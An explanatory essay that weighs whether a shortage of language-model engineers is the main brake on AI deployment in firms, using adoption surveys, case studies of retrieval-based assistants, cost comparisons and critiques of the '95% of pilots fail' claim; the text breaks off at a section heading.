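# Is a shortage of language-model engineers the main brake on AI deployment?

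## The claim and how it can be tested

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can read, write and carry out instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are the best known. Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, firms in most industries have tried LLMs, usually in small ways, such as drafting marketing copy or explaining a formula to an accountant. Deployment, meaning regular use in a firm's work beyond trials and personal chatbot use, is much rarer, and researchers disagree about what holds it back.

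One view is that a lack of expertise holds back AI deployment. To turn a language model into a reliable system, someone has to connect it to the firm's data, write its instructions, test its answers, set its permissions and monitor it afterwards. This work is called LLM engineering, and on this view too few people can do it, so firms with money and good ideas have to wait for engineers. Andrew Ng, a prominent supporter of this view who co-founded the Google Brain research group and the teaching company Coursera, wrote in his newsletter in 2025 that employers had a large unmet demand for developers who understand AI. His remark is about hiring, while the full claim is that firms would deploy much more AI if there were more such developers.

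Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations absorb a new general technology only as fast as they can reorganise around it. They compare AI to electric power, which did little for factory output until owners had redesigned the factory floor, and that took decades. If they are right, suddenly doubling the supply of engineers would help less than Ng's remark suggests, because firms would not be ready for them.

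Something other than a shortage of engineers may be the main brake on deployment. Firms may lack capital to pay for the work before it earns anything. Law may make deployment costly or risky. Managers may fear the reaction of customers, staff or the public. Or firms may simply see no use for AI, which is perhaps the least discussed possibility. In his foreword to Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (2026), Vladimír Dlouhý, president of Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, writes that many businesses are still unclear about where AI creates value. He then lists skills, investment, data, infrastructure and organisational change as essential. That may well be true, but a government or a firm can't tell from the list where to start.

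### How slow uptake is

The standard measure of AI deployment is adoption, meaning any use of AI by a firm in at least one business function. The main US source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups and produces a new estimate every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives early figures of 3.7% of firms in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025.

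In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks to whether it used AI in any business function. Measured adoption immediately jumped to between 17% and 18%, so the two series are not comparable. Under the new wording, the rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026. That is the latest figure in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy page that reprints the Census numbers.

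Since 19 October 2026, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly AI, because an executive order told federal agencies to adopt the term. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, wondered whether the new wording would affect the results. So far it does not seem to have. The last rate under the old name was 24.6%, and the next two were 24.2% and 25.0%.

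Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, counts only firms with ten or more employees. The share of these firms using AI was 7.7% in 2021 and 20% in 2025, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. National figures for 2026 are much higher. Germany's share rose from 26% to 37% in one year, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the federal statistical office. Finland's rose 17 percentage points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

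By this measure, uptake is not slow, but most firms still make limited use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57% of AI-using firms apply it in three or fewer of the fifteen business functions listed in the survey. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. In the European Central Bank's survey, only 7% of firms describe their use as significant.

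Any explanation has to account for firms that adopt AI quickly but soon stop expanding its use. A shortage of engineers fits this pattern, because a chatbot subscription needs no engineer, while a system that reads customer records and updates orders needs several weeks of an engineer's time. But the pattern fits just as well with another explanation, that firms may have stopped because the subscription gave them most of what they wanted.

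### Why published rates run from about 20% to over 70%

Published estimates for nearly the same months differ by a factor of four, so people can choose one that supports their argument.

| What the figure counts | Who or what supplies the answer | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms with AI in any business function in the past two weeks | The firm | December 2025 | 18% |
| EU firms with ten or more employees that use AI | The firm | 2025 | 20% |
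| US firms, as in the top row, but weighted by employment | The firm | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | Workers | November 2025 | 41% |
| Customers of the payments company Ramp that pay for an AI product | Payment records | December 2025 | 46.6% |
| Firms in four countries that actively use AI | Senior executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| US firms that use AI, weighted by employment | Senior executives | November 2025 | 78% |

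A survey's AI adoption rate depends partly on how it weights firms. A plain count treats a bakery with three staff the same as a bank with 50,000. In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but provide under 27% of jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of jobs. Large firms also use AI more. In Willison's averages of the Census data up to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used it, against 23.3% of those with one to four. Weighting by employment therefore raises the rate, which then measures the share of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere, though most of those workers may never use it themselves.

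Allen (2026) compares three of these surveys in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and thinks differences in sampling and in the unit counted are the biggest reason for the spread. These differences matter, but the Census working paper suggests they explain less of it than Allen thinks. Weighting the Bureau's own data by employment raised the rate from 18% to 32%, while the executives' survey, weighted the same way and fielded in the same season, gave 78%. The remaining gap of roughly 46 points must come mostly from who answers and what that person counts as use.

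Both have a large effect. An executive knows about projects that a bookkeeper filling in a government form does not, and may also, as Allen notes, feel some pressure to report AI as a sign of efficiency. Census respondents may still under-report AI use because they take the question to mean something substantial, as some did under the old wording. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's interviews, in which some respondents first answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. When the wording changed, the measured rate in manufacturing rose by 159%.

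Ramp's own figure has different faults. The company sells corporate cards and expense software, and it counts a customer as an AI user if that customer pays an AI supplier. By September 2026 more than half of its customers did. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which includes the series, says that it leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, and that it does not measure how much a firm uses what it buys. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses, so the figure could contain errors in both directions.

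For deployment, the most important difference between these figures is whether they count occasional use. In the survey of individuals that Allen reports, about 41% of American workers had used generative AI for work by November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Among the executives surveyed for the 78% figure, the largest group used AI for an hour a week or less. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools, which seems right. For the share of firms that have adopted AI, Allen prefers the Census rate. None of the figures in the table measures deployment.

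### What would count as a shortage

Employers may have trouble finding AI engineers even when there is no shortage in the economist's sense. For example, a firm will struggle to hire if it offers €70,000 for someone the market pays €120,000, or if it requires ten years of experience with a technology that is four years old.

The stricter idea comes from the 1950s, when American employers complained that they could not get enough engineers and scientists. In *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel* (1957), David Blank and George Stigler reasoned that if demand had outrun supply at the old salaries, employers would have raised them. They found that engineers' pay had fallen relative to that of comparable occupations and concluded that there was no shortage. Two years later, Kenneth Arrow and William Capron added that pay takes time to catch up, so while demand keeps growing, firms can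 have vacancies they cannot fill at the going rate, even as pay rises. They called this a dynamic shortage.

If there is a shortage of LLM engineers, their pay should rise faster than pay for similar work, and vacancies should persist even when employers offer the going rate. If pay rises but vacancies don't last, the market is working, though employers have to pay more to hire.

Whether there is a shortage of engineers and whether expertise is the main brake on deployment are separate questions. Expertise can hold deployment back without a shortage. If engineers are expensive, every vacancy may fill within weeks while thousands of small firms never advertise one because they can't afford the salary. There could also be a real shortage, with AI laboratories bidding for a few hundred specialists, that might not affect a furniture maker's use of AI.

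### A rule for when a firm deploys

It helps to write down the choice a firm faces. A firm with a possible AI project should go ahead when

p × V > L + M + C + R

where p is the chance that the system works well enough to keep, V is what it would then be worth to the firm, L is the cost of expert labour, M is the model fees, C is the cost of complying with the law, and R is the expected loss from errors and from a bad public reaction.

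Expertise adds a cost, L, but it also raises p, because good engineers build systems that work more often. They also lower R by catching some errors before customers do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system would be worth €400,000 and has a 30% chance of working, so its expected value is €120,000. Expert labour costs €90,000, model fees €10,000, compliance €10,000 and expected losses €20,000. These total €130,000, so the firm does not go ahead. If engineers become a third cheaper, the total falls to €100,000 and the project goes ahead. If their pay stays the same but better engineers raise the chance of success to 40%, the expected value rises to €160,000 and the project goes ahead by a wider margin. Removing the compliance cost would only bring the firm to break-even.

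If the project's value is halved to €200,000, the firm still rejects it even when engineers are both cheaper and better, because the expected return is €80,000 and the cost is €100,000. No plausible improvement in the supply of engineers would make such a low-value project worthwhile.

Among the rival explanations, law affects C and public fear mostly affects R. The view that firms see no use for AI concerns V, or more exactly the firm's estimate of V, which is all a manager can act on. Capital is not in the rule because it is a separate condition. The firm pays for labour and fees before it collects the value, so a project can pass the test and still fail for lack of cash or credit.

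V is the hardest part to guess. A firm may see no use for AI because there is none, or because nobody there has worked out where AI would create value in its operations and how to reorganise around it. The second case is the mapping problem. Solving it takes knowledge of the business as much as of language models, and more LLM engineers might not supply that. A defender of the expertise explanation could still claim the mapping problem as support, because the firm lacks knowledge.

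### Four tests for the main brake

Development economists have asked a similar question about countries. *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), by Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco, argues against giving poor countries long lists of reforms, because governments cannot do everything at once and fixing one problem at random may achieve nothing while a worse one remains. It proposes looking for the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would raise growth most. Two of its cases, Brazil and El Salvador, were both growing slowly. Brazil had plenty of profitable projects but very high interest rates, so finance was the problem. El Salvador could borrow cheaply but had too few projects worth funding, so more lending would have done little good.

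Hausmann, Bailey Klinger and Rodrigo Wagner later turned the approach into a manual, *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice: A "Mindbook"* (2008), with four tests that apply fairly well to firms and AI.

A binding constraint should have a high shadow price, meaning that one more unit of the scarce resource would be worth a lot to those who need it. In the example above, an extra month of engineering that raised the chance of success by five points would be worth €20,000 to the firm with the €400,000 project and €10,000 to the firm with the €200,000 project. If a month costs €15,000, only the first firm would want it. A high shadow price shows up as pay premiums and high day rates if engineers are the constraint, or as high interest rates and refused loans if capital is.

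If a shortage of engineers is the main brake, giving firms only expertise should raise deployment, and by more than giving them only money. This is the most convincing of the four tests and the hardest to arrange, because an AI boom tends to bring more engineers, more money and better models in the same year. Only an experiment or a sharp change in one factor can separate their effects cleanly.

If an obstacle is the main brake on deployment, firms should also be trying to get round it. Firms short of engineers would borrow them from suppliers, retrain their own programmers or buy finished products that need little integration (connecting an AI system to existing software, data and routines). Firms that fear the law would keep AI away from regulated decisions or launch in another country. If nobody is trying to get round a supposed obstacle, it is probably not the main one.

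If a shortage of language-model engineers is the main brake on AI deployment, the firms that need those engineers least should deploy AI most. The paper's analogy is the Sahara, where an observer can infer that water is scarce because there are many camels and few hippos. The camels of AI would be firms that already employ software engineers, or whose tasks need hardly any engineering. At first sight the data fit this prediction. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives an adoption rate of 39.7% for the information sector, which includes software, and about 14% for retail. In Finland the figure for publishing and ICT services is 96%.

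But software firms differ from shops in more than their staff. Their work is mostly text and code, which language models handle best, so V is higher for them as well as p. A fair test would compare firms in the same trade with and without engineers on staff. Firm size also complicates the comparison, because American firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nine, whereas adoption should fall steadily as firms get smaller if in-house expertise or money decided everything. The smallest firms may use it more than slightly larger ones because they have few systems to connect and nobody to persuade, and can get a lot out of a chatbot without hiring anyone.

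## What it takes to put a language model to work in a firm

*An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (Bourdin, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) describes one small deployment from the first meeting to daily use. An environmental testing laboratory in France, with about 200 employees, built an assistant that answers staff questions from the laboratory's operating procedures. Two members of its five-person IT team did the programming part-time. Neither had built anything like it before, and the assistant went into use within three weeks.

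The researchers were testing a step-by-step method they had written for such projects. The two developers were newcomers, but they therefore had specialist advice that most small firms lack. This is also a single case, and in some ways an easy one, so it helps to compare it with larger systems.

### The stages and the skills they need

Choosing the task takes knowledge of the business, which an expert in language models may not have. The laboratory's project group had six people: the two developers, the head of the department, a colleague with more than twenty years' experience, and two staff who represented a team of 15 users. They settled on one narrow use, answering questions from nine documents. When Transurban, an Australian toll-road company, planned an assistant for its customers, its staff went through call-centre logs and other records of customer contact and found five things that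 customers needed most, such as paying for a trip or sorting out an invoice (Yang, Fu and colleagues, *RAGVA*, 2025).

Getting access to the data is mostly ordinary software work. This was easy for the laboratory, which had seven Word files and two spreadsheets with nothing confidential in them, but many firms find it hard. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, a 2025 interview study, lists data preparation among the main difficulties, and most of the companies in it had not got past a prototype.

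Sometimes only people who know the business can put the data in order. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) covers 51 successful AI deployments, including one at an American logistics company that receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year. The company had about 750 invoice templates, most of them repetitive, and nobody had reviewed them. Staff had to clear out the duplicates before AI could work.

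Retrieval is the first stage that needs LLM engineering. A language model isn't trained on a firm's internal documents, so the system has to find the relevant passages and give them to the model along with the question. The laboratory's developers cut the documents into pieces of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They used a small model to turn each piece, and each question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then picked the three pieces closest in meaning to the question and passed them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model.

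The first instructions to that model were a single sentence telling it to answer the question from the passages supplied. Other systems need much longer instructions, and many also need tools, which are functions the model can call to look up an order or send a refund. Writing instructions is LLM engineering and building a tool is ordinary programming, but someone who knows the business has to decide which refunds the system may approve.

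The next step is to write a test set and choose a pass mark. The laboratory's users wrote 42 realistic questions and added eight that the documents could not answer, to see whether the assistant would admit it didn't know. The experienced colleague supplied the right answers. The group then required more than 80% of the assistant's answers to be correct, the rest to be no worse than incomplete or "I don't know", and none to contradict the procedures. The first version failed, with 17 correct answers, 19 incomplete ones and 14 wrong ones.

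The developers made six changes, starting with the most frequent cause of error. The skills they needed were mixed.

| What went wrong | What the team did | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of a spreadsheet had lost their column headings | Stored each row separately, with its headings | Ordinary software work |
| The search overlooked rare technical words | Added a keyword search beside the search by meaning | LLM engineering |
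| A second spreadsheet used crosses and colours to convey information | Rewrote it by hand as sentences | Knowledge of the business |
| Some pieces broke off in the middle of key sentences | Cut the documents at section breaks | LLM engineering |
| The model answered from its general knowledge | Told it to use only the information supplied | LLM engineering |
| The search missed useful passages | Took five passages from each search instead of three | LLM engineering |

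Afterwards the assistant gave 44 correct answers, 7 incomplete ones and no wrong ones. (These add up to 51 for 50 questions, so one count is probably off by one. The paper's overall rate is 86%.) But one of the changes, telling the model to use only the information supplied, made it decline three questions that it had previously answered correctly.

Four of the six fixes needed LLM engineering, so the skill matters. But two newcomers with a good manual learned enough of it in about 50 hours, and newer models make some of it unnecessary. The nine documents total fewer than 30,000 tokens, and Bourdin and colleagues note that some models can take in more than 100,000 at once, so a team today could give the model every document with every question. Three of the four LLM-engineering fixes would then be unnecessary. The team would still have to check that the model doesn't overlook material in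 the middle of a long text, as earlier models did, and somebody would still have to write the 50 questions.

Larger firms put much more work into testing. Nubank, a digital bank with over 100 million users, has five customer-support assistants in regular use. Gupta (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, concludes that how fast the bank can improve them depends on how well it tests them. Nubank uses a second language model to grade the answers, which takes specialist work because someone has to check the grader too. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an assistant that sorts urgent cases in a regulated field. Automatic grades matched human ones in 76% to 92% of cases on objective criteria, but in only about 60% on qualities such as empathy, so experts in the subject had to test the assistant themselves over several rounds.

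The laboratory hardly had to deal with permissions and security, because its documents contained no secrets and it could send them to OpenAI. Transurban's customers type in names and billing details, so its system masks these before the text reaches the model, and it filters both questions and answers. Most of this is security work that IT departments already do. The newer work is guarding against customers who try to get the model to break its rules. Pereira and colleagues selected only successful projects, so their finding that security requirements stopped none of the 51 doesn't show how often security stops projects.

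The laboratory's developers added a simple page to software that the staff already used. Connecting to old software is usually harder. The logistics company's invoices came by email, fax and telephone, and the new system had to read them all and enter the results in the accounting software. The project took eight weeks, and the number of staff on the task fell from seven to two. Such integration work is ordinary programming, and AI is making it cheaper. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026), a language model set up the merging of several data sources in about 1.9 hours per case, for roughly $9, while people needed at least 19 hours to get results of similar quality.

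Staff training requires people who understand both the job and the tool. The logistics company put two junior IT employees on the project from the first day so that it could run the system without its supplier. Many firms do less. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries and found that many employers provide AI tools but fewer provide training, even though training should be easy to arrange in software.

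Monitoring begins once people start using the system. The laboratory's assistant has a button for reporting a wrong answer. The experienced colleague receives each report, gives the user the right answer and checks whether the documents contain it. If they don't, the colleague adds it, and if they do, the developers look for the fault. In the first week users found two questions the assistant got wrong, and the team added both to the test set. A customer-service system described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) passes unresolved conversations to staff, along with the passages it found, and its developers test every update on earlier cases before releasing it.

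Monitoring can also show that few people want a system that works. At TVS SCS UK, a British supply-chain company, employees sent an internal assistant more than 500 prompts in its first two months and about 250 in the next two, according to *TVS Sidekick* (2025). To fix that, engineers would first have to learn what the staff would find useful.

### How much depends on the specialist

When Pereira and colleagues asked what had been hardest to fix, 77% of the answers concerned change management, data quality or process redesign. Many interviewees called the technology the easiest part. Similar projects took very different lengths of time. One technology company launched AI customer support in six months, while an executive at a large bank said a similar project there took several years.

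This is evidence against a pure shortage of LLM engineers, but it is weaker than it looks. Every project in the sample succeeded, so the sample leaves out firms that failed because they lacked technical skill. The interviewees were executives and project leaders, who see more of the reorganisation than of the coding. One of them also described a shortage, but of a different kind of person: "we lack people who understand the process AND understand the AI".

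An obvious way round a shortage of specialists is to have AI do their work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Oracle, the database company, in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* An engineer there had spent four months building a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries for another part of the company. The job was more specialised than the laboratory's and included training a small model and getting it to run without graphics chips.

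The researchers used the record of this job to list 17 requirements that the engineer had established and six matters that the customer had left open, such as when to start measuring response time. They then had 15 models question a simulated customer, which was another language model that knew the facts of the real case. The customer opened with an incomplete request, and the models had to find out the rest. The best models recovered just over 80% of the requirements that the customer had held back. Across all 15, the models missed or misstated 40%. Their final documents also omitted about a fifth of the facts that the customer had told them. An automatic judge labeled the results and agreed with human checkers on only about 71% of these labels, so the 40% is approximate.

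In the second half of the test, agents had to build the system. It had to get at least 60% of answers right on a standard test, have no more than 10 of 100 real queries rejected by the database, and return nine in ten responses in under 15 seconds. Two of eight runs met all three targets, and the engineer's own system was more accurate than either. Half the runs missed the target for real queries, including the one that was most accurate on the standard test.

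One model missed the speed requirement by about a second but passed when the researchers ran it in different coding software, so the pass rate may well rise quickly. For now, agents can do much of the programming but are less reliable at finding out what the customer needs and checking the result against real work, which are the parts of the job that depend most on the business.

### When model fees cost more than engineers

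Suppose a firm's customer-service assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month, each using about 5,000 tokens for instructions, retrieved passages and replies. That makes 50 million tokens a month. Bourdin and colleagues give a price of about $1 per million tokens for good models in August 2025, so the firm would pay about $50 a month in model fees. Two engineers working for four months, at an assumed $15,000 a month each including overheads, would cost $120,000, as much as 200 years of model fees.

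Prices vary a lot between models, but the price hardly matters here. At $20 per million tokens, the fees would be only $1,000 a month. They would exceed the cost of the engineers within a year only if the price were above $200 per million. If upkeep takes half of one engineer's time, it adds another $7,500 a month.

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a firm's code, changes it, runs tests and tries again. It uses far more tokens than a customer conversation because it rereads much of what it has already seen at every step. If it takes 60 steps and reads 50,000 tokens at each, one task uses 3 million tokens, the same as 600 of those conversations.

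Few people publish what such runs cost. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether AI can predict the effects of changing a company, reports a total of 280 runs of ten models in October 2026, each lasting 40 to 90 minutes. The fees came to $1,202, or about $4.30 a run. These were not coding agents, and the average includes some cheap models, but an hour of coding by an agent probably costs at least a few dollars too.

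The table compares these fees with the cost of labour. It spreads the $120,000 over two years, which is $5,000 a month, and adds the $7,500 for upkeep.

| | Support assistant at $1 per million tokens | Support assistant at $20 per million tokens | Agent at $4.30 a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per conversation or task | $0.005 | $0.10 | $4.30 |
| Fees for 10,000 a month | $50 | $1,000 | $43,000 |
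| Labour per month | $12,500 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Monthly number at which fees equal labour | 2.5 million | 125,000 | About 2,900 |

A team of 20 programmers would reach 2,900 tasks a month if each gave the agent about seven a day. In practice the fees would exceed the cost of labour at fewer tasks, because a firm can buy a finished coding agent and install it with much less than eight months of engineering.

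Expert labour is nearly the whole cost of the support assistant, so cheaper models would make almost no difference to the decision to build it. For heavy use of agents, fees are the larger cost, and a firm with enough engineers could still find them too expensive. A firm pays agent fees task by task and can stop if the results disappoint, but it has to pay the $120,000 before the support assistant answers any customers.

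The amount can be much smaller. The laboratory's project took about 70 hours of staff time, including 20 from people outside IT, plus a few tens of euros in model fees. At $100 an hour, or roughly $15,000 a month, the staff time comes to $7,000. Most of the difference from $120,000 is probably because the laboratory didn't have to handle customers' personal data, connect to other systems or serve thousands of users. That is mainly work for ordinary software engineers.

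### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025 news media around the world reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA, which develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. Between January and June 2025 the team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

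The 95% refers to AI tools made for a specific task, not general chatbots. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one to use successfully. The other 95% therefore include the 80% that never ran a pilot. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who criticised the report, points out that a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. By contrast, 50% of organisations had piloted a general chatbot and 40% had put one to use.

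The report also defines success in two ways. In a note to the chart, a tool is successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable indicators, and the appendix says the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. A useful system that had not yet changed the firm's profits might meet only the second definition.

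The percentages are based on very small numbers. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three organisations. If it was three, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. His own figure of a quarter has the same weakness, since 20% of 52 is about ten organisations. The Fortune (2025) article that spread the claim gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, well above the numbers in the report.

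Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor quoted in Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), read the report several times and found no further support for the 95% figure. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* (2026) argues that six months is too short, because large changes to company technology usually take 12 to 18 months to show results. Wiblin adds that all four authors work on agent software, which the report recommends as the remedy. Goedecke compares the figure with failure rates of 61% and 84% from older studies of IT projects. Even an accurate figure for AI would need such a comparison. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global, 42% of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier.

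The comparison of bought and built systems bears more directly on expertise. About 67% of the systems that firms developed with outside suppliers reached deployment, against about 33% of those they built themselves. Suppliers bring people who have done the job before, so we would expect this gap if firms lacked skilled staff. But Challapally and colleagues warn that firms which buy may differ from firms which build, for instance in how well they choose suppliers. Firms may also keep their most awkward projects in-house. The two rates also don't fit the rest of the report. The overall rate must lie between them, yet the chart gives 25%, so the researchers must have counted success differently in the two places.

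They reject the idea that talent is the core barrier and blame tools that don't retain corrections or adapt to the way people work. A second Fortune article (2025) attributed the same finding to people and organisations not knowing how to use the tools or design work around them. The laboratory's experience supports the second explanation. Its language model did not learn from its mistakes, but the assistant improved every week because one employee collected the errors and others corrected them. Neither job required a rare specialist, though someone had to think of organising the work that way.

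### Why the gains come late

Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein observed something similar in *Technical Progress and Co-Invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), which studied how large organisations moved from mainframes to networks of smaller machines. The new machines were cheaper and improved every year, but buyers had to rewrite their programs and reorganise their work to use them. They called this co-invention, because the users had to do part of the inventing. Organisations benefited from the new machines only after doing this work, and those with complicated systems were slow to switch because they had the most to rebuild.

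Clearing out the logistics company's duplicate templates was co-invention on a small scale. A translation company in the Stanford interviews first added AI to its recruitment process without changing the process, and the attempt failed, partly because the screening took no account of bias. The second time, the chief executive took charge and the team mapped the whole process before building anything. The team finished in about a month and cut the time spent on each vacancy from three hours to three minutes. Mapping the process was part of the co-invention, and the second team needed to know at least as much about recruitment as about language models.

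Some firms have already done part of this work for other reasons. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used American job advertisements to compare firms that labour-market competition had pushed into different amounts of remote work during the pandemic. A 10-percentage-point higher share of remote jobs in a firm's hiring in 2021 and 2022 went with a 0.4-point higher share of advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024. Firms that went remote had invested in data systems, cloud services and security, and had hired more technical and managerial staff, all of which help with AI. Advertisements show what a firm wants to hire for, not whether it has deployed AI. Still, the result suggests that two firms with the same LLM engineers and the same project may face quite different costs.

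Co-invention can also make a firm worse off at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses US Census Bureau survey data from 2017 and 2021 on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. The data are older than ChatGPT and cover systems that learn from data to make predictions or decisions, such as cameras that spot faulty products, rather than language models. Plants that used more AI were less productive in the short run, by 1.33% for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use. Early adopters that survived this dip then grew faster on average than other manufacturers.

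The dip was deepest in older plants. About half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, which suggests that the new systems disrupted the old routines before anything replaced them. A chatbot for office staff probably disrupts less than a change to a production line. But if adopting language models causes a similar dip, a measurement taken six months after a pilot would fall inside it, and a project that would eventually succeed could look the same as one that never would.

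McElheran and colleagues also used a method designed to separate the effect of AI from other differences between plants, and estimated a much larger loss of about 44%. They do not regard this as typical, since it applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting AI that went ahead because a lack of AI skills at the plant did not hold them back. These plants had the skills to adopt AI but still suffered early losses.

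## What firms answer when asked why they do not use AI

Unlike the laboratory, the logistics company and the factories, most firms have not decided to use AI. Eurostat and the US Census Bureau ask firms why in large official surveys, and the answers seem to contradict each other. In the EU, most firms that considered AI but don't use it say they lack the expertise. In the United States, most firms with no plans to use AI say it isn't applicable to their business, and hardly any mention a shortage of skilled staff.

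Eurostat's results therefore seem to support the expertise explanation, while the Census Bureau's seem to contradict it. But the two agencies asked very different groups of firms, and counting the firms in each group removes most of the contradiction.

### Who answers Eurostat's question

Eurostat's yearly technology survey covers about 157,000 firms with ten or more employees, in all industries except farming, mining and finance. It asks firms that don't use AI whether they have ever considered it. Only those that have considered it get a list of eight possible reasons for not going ahead, and they can tick as many as they like.

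*Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), uses the 2025 answers from Eurostat's table isoc_eb_ai. The share that cites cost comes from AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026). The last column converts each percentage into a number of firms per 100 surveyed.

| Reason for not using AI | Share of firms that considered AI and don't use it | Out of every 100 firms |
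|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.3% | 7.8 |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 6.0 |
| Data protection and privacy | 52.7% | 5.9 |
| Costs seem too high | 38.4% | 4.3 |
| AI is not useful for the firm | 17.8% | 2.0 |

The numbers in the last column are small because only firms that considered AI and don't use it are asked for a reason. They make up about 11 of every 100 firms. About 20 use AI, and the remaining 69 have never considered it. Eurostat publishes the expertise figure both as 70.31% of those firms and as 7.76% of all firms.

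(Eurostat's own overview article gives slightly different percentages, such as 70.89% for expertise. Those are the 2024 answers. Between the two years the share citing expertise hardly moved, the share citing data protection rose by about four points, and the share calling AI useless fell by about three.)

In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, an article for Euronews, Markeviciute notes that only 2.09% of firms with 50 to 249 employees call AI useless, and infers that most of them understand it might be useful. But that is a percentage of all firms of this size, and only about 15% of them were asked the question. More than half had never considered AI, and what they think of it is unknown. The AI Council at BCCI concludes more carefully that firms that considered AI mostly did not reject it on its merits, and adds that the data don't show why other firms don't use it.

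Dividing Markeviciute's figures by AI World's gives the share of firms in each size class that considered AI but do not use it. Among firms with 250 or more employees, this share is about 16%. Another 55% already use AI, and Eurostat does not ask the remaining 29% why they don't. The answers are therefore fairly informative about large firms, but small firms dominate the overall figures, which cover only a small part of the non-users.

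Large firms cite a lack of expertise almost as often as small ones. Among firms that considered AI but don't use it, 65.1% of large firms give this reason, against 69.2% of medium-sized firms and 70.9% of firms with 10 to 49 employees. AI World takes this as a sign that the skills problem runs through the whole economy. That may be right, but the large and small firms in these figures aren't comparable. Large firms that still don't use AI are in a minority, and perhaps hold back because their systems are old or their work is sensitive. Small firms that have even considered AI are probably more ambitious than other small firms.

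### How many firms expertise could move

Going by these answers, the share of EU firms using AI would rise from 20% to at most 28% if every firm had all the expertise it wanted.

The number could well be smaller, because firms tick several reasons. The five percentages in the table add up to 233%, so the average firm ticked at least two. Of the firms that considered AI, 53.6% cite unclear legal consequences, so at most 46.4% can cite a lack of expertise without also citing legal uncertainty. That is about 5 in 100 of all firms, or only 2 if the two reasons overlap as much as possible. Whether firms that cite both would start using AI depends on their legal concern. An experienced engineer could probably settle a vague doubt about where customer data goes, for example, but not a doubt about who is liable for a wrong medical recommendation.

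Even 8 in 100 isn't many. The share of EU firms using AI rose 6.5 percentage points in one year, from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, partly because Eurostat added an eighth technology, generative AI, to its definition. Completely removing the most common complaint would therefore add only slightly more than the EU gained that year with the complaint still in place.

This calculation has two large gaps. It assumes that expertise would not help the 69 firms that never considered AI, though some of them may have ignored it because nobody on staff understood it. It also covers only adoption, which can take as little as a single subscription. Eurostat doesn't ask the 20 firms that already use AI what stops them from using it more, and a shortage of LLM engineers would matter most to them.

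### Who answers the Census Bureau's question

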